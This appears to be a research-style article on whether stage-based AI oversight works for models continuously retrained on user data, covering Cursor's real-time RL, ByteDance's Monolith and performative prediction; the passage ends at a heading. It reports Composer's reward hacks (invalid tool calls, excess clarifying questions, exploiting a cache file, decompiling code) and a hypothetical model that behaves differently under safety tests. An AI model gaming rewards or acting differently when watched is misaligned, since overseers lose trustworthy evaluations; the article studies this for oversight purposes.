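# Lifecycle-based oversight of AI models that are continuously retrained on their own deployment data

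## What does lifecycle oversight assume about a model?

Lifecycle oversight governs artificial intelligence (AI) by attaching duties to the stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment and retirement. A developer might have to document its data while building a model, test the model before release, monitor it for faults during use, and withdraw it safely at the end. This arrangement suits a product that stays the same between stages, as many AI models do. But some developers retrain their models every week, every few hours or continuously, using records of what users clicked, rated, accepted or corrected. The models' own earlier outputs helped to produce those records. Whether checks at set stages are reliable for such a model depends on what must be true of a model for a check to be informative.

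### From training to release

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function that takes an input, such as a question or a viewing history, and computes an output, such as an answer or a ranked list of videos. Its weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine which output each input produces, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a computer runs the model on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Reading the weights tells an engineer little about how the model will behave, so developers learn about a model mostly by testing it. An evaluation is an organised set of tests, such as questions with known answers or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, and release (or deployment) means putting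 a checkpoint into service.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes a fixed order for these steps in the large language models behind chatbots: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the developer stops changing the weights. This keeps training separate from use, so the model learns nothing from the people who talk to it. The developer may later train a new checkpoint on their feedback, but that checkpoint then goes through its own evaluation and release.

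### The stages in the NIST and OECD models

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide with a widely used account of the stages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it and is now revising it. NIST groups the work into design, development, deployment and operation. In design, people set the system's purpose, state assumptions, and gather and clean data. In development, they build, train and test the model. In deployment, they pilot the system and check that it works with older systems and complies with the law. In operation, they regularly assess the system's output and effects. NIST spreads testing across the whole lifecycle, from checking design assumptions to tracking incidents in service.

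The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, divides the lifecycle more finely. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised in 2023 and 2024) lists seven phases: plan and design; collect and process data; build a model or adapt an existing one; test, evaluate, verify and validate; deploy; operate and monitor; and retire.

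Both documents treat oversight as continuing after deployment, though critics of lifecycle oversight sometimes write as if it meant a single inspection. The OECD describes its phases as often iterative and "not necessarily sequential", and it changed its definition of an AI system in 2023 partly because some systems continue to evolve after deployment. NIST wants developers to test systems before deployment "and regularly while in operation". It also asks them to monitor systems in production, plan for incidents and changes, and have a way to switch off a system that departs from its intended use. It warns that some risks are latent at first and may grow as a system adapts. The international standard ISO/IEC 5338 has similar provisions for continuous validation and for monitoring for decay and the need to retrain, judging by the catalogue summary in iTeh Standards' *Information technology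 — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes*.

NIST's framework is deliberately non-prescriptive, so each organisation decides what "regularly" means, which could be once a year or once an hour. The methods are also unsettled. NIST (2026) gathered current practice in monitoring after deployment, drawing on three workshops held in 2025, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it.

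### Three assumptions behind a check

However often a check takes place, its result is informative only under certain conditions.

Lifecycle oversight assumes that the model evaluators test is the model people use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sets out this assumption for a government safety institute, which receives a model, tests it and writes a report before the same model goes into service. The report is informative to the public because the tested model and the model in service are the same. NIST makes the same assumption when it asks for a demonstration that "the AI system to be deployed" is valid, reliable and safe. A frozen checkpoint meets this condition for as long as it stays in service, though outsiders may struggle to confirm this because companies disclose little about when they update their models.

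The test data also have to resemble the data the model receives in use, and the model must not be changing those data. NIST asks for test sets that are "representative of conditions of expected use". Conditions can change independently of the model, as when a new disease appears or programmers adopt a new software library. The resulting change in the statistical pattern of the model's data is called distribution shift. The problem is harder when the model causes the shift. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, draw on fifteen years of applied work in government and give the example of a prosecutor's office that scores cases to decide which to pursue first. The score determines which cases get attention, which witnesses investigators interview and which evidence they analyse. It therefore helps determine which cases prove viable, and those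 outcomes become the training data for the next model. They find the same loop in a Mexican system for targeting social services and in a clinical system that predicts which HIV patients will stop coming for care.

De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that drift is inevitable in such systems, and that a validation result holds only for one place and period. Their examples show that the loop exists, since it follows from how each office uses its scores, but not how strong it is. A weak loop might do little harm to a test result. In the prosecutor example, a frozen scoring model would influence case outcomes just as a retrained one does, so freezing the weights keeps the model the same but does not stop it from changing its surroundings.

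Finally, there has to be time for review between changes. NIST expects someone to determine whether deployment "should proceed", which makes sense only if deployment can be held until they decide. Computers can run and mark some tests quickly, but others take longer because they need people. To find out whether a model could help with a biological weapon, for example, experts probe it with increasingly sophisticated requests, judge how much dangerous information it returns, and write up their findings.

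### How often the weights change

How restrictive these conditions are depends on how often the weights change. Suppose a full review takes four weeks from the handover of a checkpoint to a decision.

| Pattern of change | New checkpoints in a year | New checkpoints during a four-week review |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0 | 0 |
| Yearly update | 1 | usually 0 |
| Weekly update | 52 | 4 |
| Update every four hours | 2,190 | 168 |
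| Online learning | no natural count | no natural count |

A developer that updates its model yearly has ample time for the review. If it updates weekly, the checkpoint under review is four versions old by the time reviewers reach a verdict, unless the developer delays releases or shortens the review to a few days. At six updates a day, only automated tests are fast enough, so people have to use their judgement beforehand, when they design the tests and set the pass mark. All three schedules are forms of periodic retraining, in which the developer collects deployment data, trains a new checkpoint and releases it. Each checkpoint is a fixed object that someone could test, however briefly it is in use, and a developer who regrets a release can return to the previous one (rollback).

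Online learning leaves no fixed model to examine, because the weights change with each new piece of data that arrives during deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks whether such a model becomes a new version after a million interactions or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary. A developer can still save checkpoints periodically, but the deployed model will have changed by the time anyone examines one.

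How often a model is updated is a poor guide to how much each update changes it. A yearly update may replace a model with a far more capable one, while a single step of online learning may barely change the weights. The table shows how much time there is for review between updates.

### Changes outside the weights

When a chatbot remembers a user's name, the software around the model has usually stored a note and added it to the text that the model processes before answering. Retrieved documents and prompts, the instructions that a developer or user gives the model, are added in the same way. All of these can alter the output without changing the model's weights, so they don't count as learning in the sense used here. An operator can delete a harmful document, but removing a harmful pattern that online learning has written into the weights means changing the weights. The Oxford Martin AI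 Governance Initiative compares this to brain surgery and thinks nobody can do it reliably. The comparison is a little too bleak for a developer who has kept earlier checkpoints, because rolling back to one removes the pattern, although it also removes everything useful that the model has learned since.

But a system can change even when its model's weights are frozen. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, criticise what they call model-level governance, meaning measures based on a model's capability profile, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards on the model itself. They argue that these measures become less effective as more capability comes from "non-model gains", improvements that do not depend on a better base model. One source is extra computation when the model answers, which allowed Qwen3-4B,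 a small open model, to match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. Another is the tools connected to a model. Google's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. A third is access to restricted assets, such as classified data, that the original testers did not have.

Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model still sets the limits and remains a sensible place to intervene, since Big Sleep and similar demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They want to complement model-level governance, not replace it. They worry that cheap additions to a model put dangerous capabilities within reach of more people, even where the upper limit stays the same. A pre-release test can therefore go out of date even when the model's weights are frozen. In that case, an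 evaluator at least knows that the weights haven't changed and can look for the cause of any change in capability in the tools, the prompts or the computing budget. When the weights are changing too, the evaluator can no longer rule them out.

### The argument that evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues most directly against one-off evaluation. Its argument concerns "continual learning", a broad term for models that keep learning without being retrained from scratch, and its worked example is online learning. The argument has five premises.

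1. Evaluators test one fixed set of weights, and their report describes that set.
2. The report is informative about the model in service only because the weights there are the same.
3. In a model that learns during use, the acceptances, rejections and corrections of users change the weights.
4. The model's safety training sits in the same weights as its skills, with no barrier to protect it from new learning.
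5. Ordinary use pushes the weights in directions that matter for safety.

It follows that the report gradually stops describing the model that people use, although nobody has attacked the model or decided to alter it.

The Initiative supports the last premise with a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Over the next six months of learning, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request. Most of them are legitimate professionals or merely annoyed, so a model that updates on user satisfaction learns to refuse less. CodeBot may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere.

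The first three premises are nearly true by definition, so the argument depends on the other two. There is good reason to accept that a model can lose its safety training as it keeps learning. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they acquire new knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and Goemans and colleagues cite this as the reason today's language models are largely static. They too expect that a model that learned in use could lose its safety training, either by accident or through data planted by an attacker. The premise about ordinary use is weaker. CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the Initiative offers no measurement of how fast any real model drifts. It says evaluations have a "half-life" but cannot put a number on it. Weights can also change with little effect on behaviour, or with a good one. And a model can learn to recognise tests during its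 original training, so that danger is not limited to models that learn in use. The argument does establish that people can no longer assume the model is safe on the basis of an old report, but only a new test could show whether it has become unsafe.

The Initiative argues that simply retesting a model that learns from every interaction is not enough, because the model will learn from the tests too and may become good at passing them without becoming safer. Developers can avoid this fairly easily by copying the weights, switching off learning in the copy and testing that, which keeps the test questions out of the training data. The copy is out of date as soon as the original learns something more, so the remaining difficulty is mostly in testing quickly enough to keep up.

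The Initiative concedes that frontier models were not yet learning this way at scale in January 2026, and it did not expect them to soon, so the argument is a forecast about the leading chatbots.

### Too slow, or the wrong structure?

This debate mixes two complaints about lifecycle oversight. The weaker one is that developers should go through the same stages of training, testing and release, but faster and with more automation. The stronger one is that stages are the wrong structure, because a model that learns from its users has no point at which building ends and use begins. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative leans towards the stronger complaint when it objects that current frameworks, including the EU AI Act, assume a line between development and deployment. However, some of its remedies, such as automatic re-evaluation after too much drift, would satisfy someone who held only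 the weaker one.

One way to separate the two complaints is to imagine that evaluation is instant and free. A developer could then fully test every weekly or four-hourly checkpoint before releasing it, so the tested model would again be the model in use. Even online learning would become manageable, because the developer could hold back each update until it passed, which would turn online learning into very rapid periodic retraining. The weaker complaint is enough to cover these cases.

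Even instant testing would not help the prosecutor's office. The test would still compare its score with outcomes that the score had helped to cause, so the result would be just as distorted. This is why De Unánue and Sobrino reject any clean separation between observing a system and intervening in it. The case for abandoning stages therefore depends less on how quickly a model changes than on how much it shapes the data its developer uses to judge it. Even a model that changes once a year can shape that data.

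## How do models learn from their own users, and how often do they change?

A model learns from its users only if its developer records what they do, turns the records into training data and trains on them. Some developers do this far more often than others. In 2022 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, described a recommender that received new weights about every minute. The developer of one coding model can replace it every five hours, while the leading chatbots usually go weeks or months between versions.

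### The steps of a retraining loop

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has described two such loops. The simpler one trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. Tab runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day.

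Cursor first logs what happened: the state of the code, Tab's suggestion, and whether the programmer accepted it. It then turns these records into a reward signal, the score that training tries to raise. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a worked example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

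0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will show nothing when the odds are worse than one in four. Cursor's real reward signal is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.

Cursor then updates the model's weights using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and training adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. Cursor releases the new checkpoint, collects programmers' reactions to it and repeats the process. Releasing a Tab checkpoint and gathering the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

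The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers otherwise worked as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab became less distracting, mainly by showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

Cursor could have achieved something similar without changing Tab's weights. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model to score each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language, and skipped those that scored below 15%. Jackson and his co-authors wanted a more general method that used what Tab had already learned about code. The separate filter is easier to oversee because a developer can examine or remove it without changing the main model.

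### Why developers want short loops

Models are retrained partly because their data go out of date. In *Monolith* (2022), Liu, Zou and colleagues at ByteDance point out that a user's interests can change from one minute to the next, whereas the patterns of language and images barely change over centuries. A video recommender that learns from last week's clicks may suggest videos that no longer interest the user. This matters less for a coding model, since programming languages and libraries change more slowly.

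The other reason comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Cursor's method for Tab relies on a result known as the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights:

∇*J*(θ) = E[ *R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) ]

θ stands for the weights, *s* for the situation (the state of the code), *a* for the model's action (a suggestion, or none) and *R* for the reward. π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes that action in that situation, and *J* is the average reward. E means an average over the actions the model takes with its current weights. Once the developer changes the weights, the existing records come from the previous model, so the formula no longer strictly applies to them. Engineers call data from the current model on-policy and data from an earlier one off-policy.

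Developers can also train on off-policy data, which comes from an earlier checkpoint, but this is riskier. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn that it makes a developer more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The training repeats a correction that the old checkpoint needed but the new one has already learned.

This gives developers a technical reason, as well as a commercial one, to resist a long review. They can get on-policy data from real users only by releasing the new checkpoint to them. If a regulator held each checkpoint for four weeks, the developer would either train on stale data or complete only about 13 rounds a year. Releasing each checkpoint to a small group of users first would expose fewer people, but Jackson and colleagues report that the signal from users is noisy and that they need large batches of data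 to make progress.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's second loop trains Composer, a larger model that works as an agent, reading a programmer's files, running commands and editing code to complete a task. Most of its training doesn't involve users. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions.

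A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but Jackson and colleagues write that "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes work out that it is running in a fake environment. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

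In March 2026 Cursor announced that it was retraining its model Composer on users' sessions, which it called "real-time RL". Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts users' responses into reward signals, uses them to adjust all the model's weights, and tests whether the new checkpoint does anything significantly worse than before. If the results are good, Cursor releases it. The whole cycle takes only about five hours, partly because most sessions are short, so feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit.

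The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. These tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public sets, and the median description is only 390 characters long. Cursor also scores code quality, efficiency and how the model interacts with the user, and it regularly replaces the tasks as use of the product changes. Jackson and colleagues don't say how large a regression would stop a release. A test that runs several times a day will also give some wrong results, and these errors can accumulate.

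Cursor checked the benefits with an A/B test, which compares results between users given the new version and users given the old one. For Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (waiting time) fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't report margins of error or the number of checkpoints. The first two measures are probably close to what the reward signal scores, so the test is good evidence that the loop improves those scores but weaker evidence that the code is better in ways users don't notice.

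### Two reward hacks

Composer also found ways to raise its reward without doing better work, which is known as reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing correctly formatted instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, a genuine attempt usually received a negative reward, but an invalid call received no penalty because the example was discarded. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid calls on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

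The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor did want it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that Composer could always benefit from asking more. Without intervention, the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function to stabilise the rate.

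In both hacks, as when Tab shows nothing, the model had an option that carried no penalty, and training favoured that option whenever a real attempt was likely to score below zero. Tab's designers included the option on purpose, but in Composer it arose by accident, in one case because of a routine decision about which data to discard. An outside reviewer who looked only at the weights, or only at the stated goal of the reward, could easily have missed it.

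### Do real users make reward hacks easier to catch?

Cursor accepts that real-time RL increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data, converts them into a signal or calculates the reward. But it argues that hacks are also more likely to be exposed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. Real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't happen. Cursor reasons that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

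The argument depends on that condition, and both hacks occurred because the reward did not capture what users wanted. A programmer who got a broken tool call or an unnecessary question may well have been annoyed, but that could not correct the model until Cursor changed how it counted such cases. Staff caught the second hack by watching a statistic other than the reward. The pre-release tests apparently did not stop the affected checkpoints, so users worked with them until someone noticed.

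Developers can catch hacks in simulation too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes two from the model's training on artificial tasks. In one kind of task, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. Composer found a leftover cache file and used it to reconstruct a deleted function signature. In another case, it decompiled Java code to recover part of a third party's software. Cursor found both hacks with AI monitoring tools, without user complaints. During the training of Composer 2, the model also started to write its reasoning into code comments or use only the terminal. Cursor occasionally added new rewards to correct such behaviour.

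Users quickly provide useful evidence about faults they can see. They are much less help with a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year, and they may not report a hack that pleases them, as with the 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people. Cursor's experience supports a narrower claim than the company makes: real use exposes some hacks to a company already monitoring the right measures, and a five-hour cycle lets it release a fix the same day.

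### A recommender that changes every minute

Composer still has distinct checkpoints that Cursor tests before release. ByteDance's Monolith, a system for training and running recommenders, went further toward continuous updating. ByteDance included it in BytePlus Recommend, a product for other businesses.

Monolith first trains a model on stored data, then continues training it on live data once it is in service. One stream of records contains users' actions, such as clicks and likes, and another contains the inputs the model used for each recommendation. A program matches the two to produce training examples. Someone may buy an item days after seeing it, so Monolith keeps unmatched records on disk until the action arrives.

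Monolith trains a copy of the model on one set of computers while another set serves users, and it regularly sends new weights from the first to the second. The models take up several terabytes, so sending all the weights each time would be impractical. Most of the weights belong to individual users or items, and only a small fraction of these change each minute. Monolith sends just the changed ones, about once a minute. If the weights for 100,000 users or items change, the update is roughly 400 megabytes. The weights shared by all users and items change more slowly, and Monolith sends them once a day, when traffic is low.

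Liu and colleagues tested the value of updating a model faster, using a public set of seven days of advertising data. They trained a model on the first five days, then replayed the last two in slices, testing the model on each slice before training on it. They measured accuracy by AUC, the percentage chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

| Time between updates | AUC with online training | AUC without it |
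|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

ByteDance researchers conclude that the interval between updates should be as short as possible. Shorter intervals helped, but the gains shrank. Cutting the interval from five hours to one gained 0.12 points, and cutting it from one hour to 30 minutes gained 0.02. The benefit was much larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where AUC was 14% to 18% higher each day. But that test compared online training with ordinary batch training, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on updating every minute.

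Monolith is much harder to evaluate than Composer. New weights take effect immediately, and the design has no test between training and use. The model in service also combines weights that are a minute old with others up to a day old. ByteDance saved a full copy of the training system's weights only once a day, to recover from crashes. An investigator who wanted to know why the model recommended something at three in the afternoon might find no saved copy from that time.

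Liu and colleagues cite two earlier recommender systems, XDL and Persia, that, like Monolith, supported some form of online training. Their paper shows what was practical in 2022, but it is not evidence of the schedule that ByteDance or anyone else uses in 2026.

### Which chatbots train on conversations?

Most large AI companies train their models on users' chats unless the user objects. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six appeared to use chats for training by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings* (Kantrowitz, March 2026) reported the same default at the same six companies. By September, Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok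 as using chats by default, while Meta's rules varied by country and gave people in the EU ways to object.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that ChatGPT improves through further training on conversations unless the user opts out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents training as a choice each user must make, although Stanford (2025) described the new arrangement as training by default. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. Both companies exclude business customers and developers who connect to the models through their own software, although OpenAI lets these customers opt in. The people whose conversations train a model are therefore not a representative sample of its users.

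Some companies are collecting more user data and others less. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that Google said in July 2026 it would train on photos and other material people upload through Search unless they opt out. That month, the team behind the coding tool Grok Build switched off data retention by default and said it was deleting the coding data it had kept, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Opting out generally affects only future training and, as Begeek notes, does not erase what a user has already shared.

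These policies establish what companies may do with conversations but give much less detail about what companies actually do. King and colleagues found that the policies often lack essential information. A five-year retention period also suggests a very different process from Cursor's, with a feedback loop that is slow and hard to trace. A conversation from 2026 could help train a checkpoint in 2031, several generations after the model that took part in it.

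### How often do chatbots change?

Jackson and colleagues, in their post on Tab, say that most developers of language models release a new one every few months and present Cursor's practice as unusual. The clearest exception among the large chatbots is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the model launched in public beta in February 2026 with a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that would improve it every week based on real use. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which the company deploys the model, collects feedback, trains on it and runs an A/B test before the next release.

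Both accounts rest largely on Musk's and the company's own descriptions. A weekly upgrade could also include changes to prompts or tools, which don't change the weights. Even if every upgrade changed the weights, this would be periodic retraining with a test before each release. Musk's plans for numbered versions suggest a slower but still rapid schedule. Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, and Basenor's *Grok 4.5, 4.6, and Tavily* reports that Musk was aiming to release 4.6 in early August and 4.7 a few weeks later.

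There is no public evidence that any frontier chatbot has begun to learn online. In March 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* still described the underlying problem as unsolved and said that companies work around it, for example through low-rank adaptation, which adds small layers of trainable weights to a frozen model. This takes little compute and preserves what the model already knows, but it suits only small updates. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, from mid-2026, lists "ongoing evaluation and improvement after deployment" among its stages of development, which is compatible with releasing separate versions.

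The fastest documented loop for a large language model is therefore still Cursor's. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI has since bought the company and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it, so a developer of a frontier chatbot now employs the people and owns the tools behind that loop. It is unknown whether SpaceXAI will use them on Grok. Cursor has not said whether the five-hour cycle continues for Composer 2.5. Its announcement of that model covers simulated tasks and new training methods but does not mention real-time RL.

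## What happens when a model alters the data it is retrained on?

Cursor and ByteDance train each new set of weights on people's reactions to an earlier set. If people would have reacted the same way to any model, this is ordinary machine learning with fresh data. If the model influences their reactions, each release changes the data for the next, and the process might settle, oscillate or diverge. The theory of performative prediction, which began with Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020), gives conditions under which the process settles and explains why a model's error in a test can differ from its error once people use it.

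### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory could never produce reliable economic forecasts, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe the 1954 replies by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections.

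Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast *ŷ* of a candidate's share of the vote, between 0 and 1, and the candidate then receives a share *R*(*ŷ*). The forecast affects the result because some voters join the likely winner and others rally to the underdog. If *R* is continuous, meaning a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, then at least one forecast comes true, with *R*(*ŷ*) = *ŷ*. The graph of *R* is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the result.

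The theorem shows that such a forecast exists, but not that it is unique or desirable. If depositors believe whatever they read about a bank, either a forecast that it will fail or a forecast that it will survive might come true if published.

### Stable and optimal models

A machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, so Perdomo and colleagues replace the single outcome with a distribution of data. They write D(θ) for the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes when a model with weights θ is in use. Each model has its own distribution, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes a single fixed one. In general, a developer can observe D(θ) only by releasing the model.

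Let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the loss, or error, of the model on one record *z*. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model's own release produces:

PR(θ) = E<sub>*z*∼D(θ)</sub> [ ℓ(*z*; θ) ]

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Changing the model's parameters θ affects this risk through both the predictions and the data.

A performatively stable model meets a different condition. It has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own release produced, with those data held fixed:

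θ<sub>PS</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*z*∼D(θ<sub>PS</sub>)</sub> [ ℓ(*z*; θ) ]

Here "arg min" means the value of θ that gives the lowest result. Retraining a stable model on its own data produces the same model, so nothing in the data is a reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

The theory also has an idealised version of periodic retraining, called repeated risk minimisation. The developer releases a model, observes the resulting data, finds the weights with the lowest loss on those data, and releases them:

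θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = G(θ<sub>*t*</sub>) = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*z*∼D(θ<sub>*t*</sub>)</sub> [ ℓ(*z*; θ) ]

Stability is fairly easy to check, because the check requires only one released model and its data. Optimality is much harder to check because, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a developer would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data that releasing that model would produce.

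### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. For a concrete version, suppose that a website has two groups of users, marked *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, and that *Y* = 1 if a user clicks on an item. The model predicts that the chance of a click is 1/2 + θ*x*. The real chance is

P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) = 1/2 + (μ + εθ)*x*.

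μ is how far each group's click rate would be from 50% without the model's influence, and ε is the strength of that influence. Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. A model with θ = 0 predicts 50% for everyone, and the groups click 60% and 40% of the time.

With squared error as the loss, the best model for data produced by θ is μ + εθ. Retraining from θ = 0 therefore gives 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and tends to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.143. This is the stable model. The performative risk works out as

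PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. Retraining never gets there.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Predicted click rate when *x* = 1 | 64.3% | 75% |
| Actual click rate when *x* = 1 | 64.3% | 67.5% |
| Performative risk | 0.2296 | 0.2250 |

The stable model's predictions are accurate on average, while the optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups by 7.5 percentage points in each direction. This exaggeration adds 0.0056 to the optimal model's error. But it also changes people, pushing the groups further apart and making individuals easier to predict, which reduces the error by 0.0102, more than offsetting the increase.

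A low error is therefore no evidence of low influence, and a developer who chooses between released models by their error alone may pick the more manipulative one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two routes to a low error by comparing a new model θ with the model φ already in service:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of θ on data that φ produced. A developer can lower it by training the model to learn existing patterns better. The term in brackets is the effect of steering people towards new patterns. If the website replaces its stable model with the optimal one, the first term is 0.2411, which is higher than the old model's loss of 0.2296, but steering lowers the total by 0.0161, to 0.2250.

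### When retraining settles down

The coin settles because the model's influence is weak compared with the pull of the training process. Perdomo and colleagues define this comparison precisely using three quantities.

- **Sensitivity, ε**, limits how much the data change when the weights change: W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. W is the earth mover's distance, the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other if they were piles of earth. ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights.
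- **Smoothness, β**, limits how fast the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to the weights) changes as the data or the weights change.
- **Strong convexity, γ**, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards in every direction. If γ is above zero, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated risk minimisation reaches it from any starting point. The remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor or better in each round:

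‖θ<sub>*t*</sub> − θ<sub>PS</sub>‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)<sup>*t*</sup> ‖θ<sub>0</sub> − θ<sub>PS</sub>‖

The proof compares what happens when a developer retrains from two different models, θ and φ. Sensitivity means that their data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖. By smoothness, switching from one dataset to the other changes the average gradient by at most βε‖θ − φ‖. Now consider the weights G(φ), which are best for φ's data, so the gradient on those data is zero there. Strong convexity means that the gradient on θ's data at the same point is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖. Putting the two limits together gives

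‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

When the factor εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor equals ε, which is 0.3. Over three retrainings, the distance to the stable model falls from 0.143 to 0.043, 0.013 and 0.004.

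Perdomo and colleagues also show that every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. When a model only weakly influences its data, ordinary retraining therefore ends up close to the lowest error available.

### Beyond the bound

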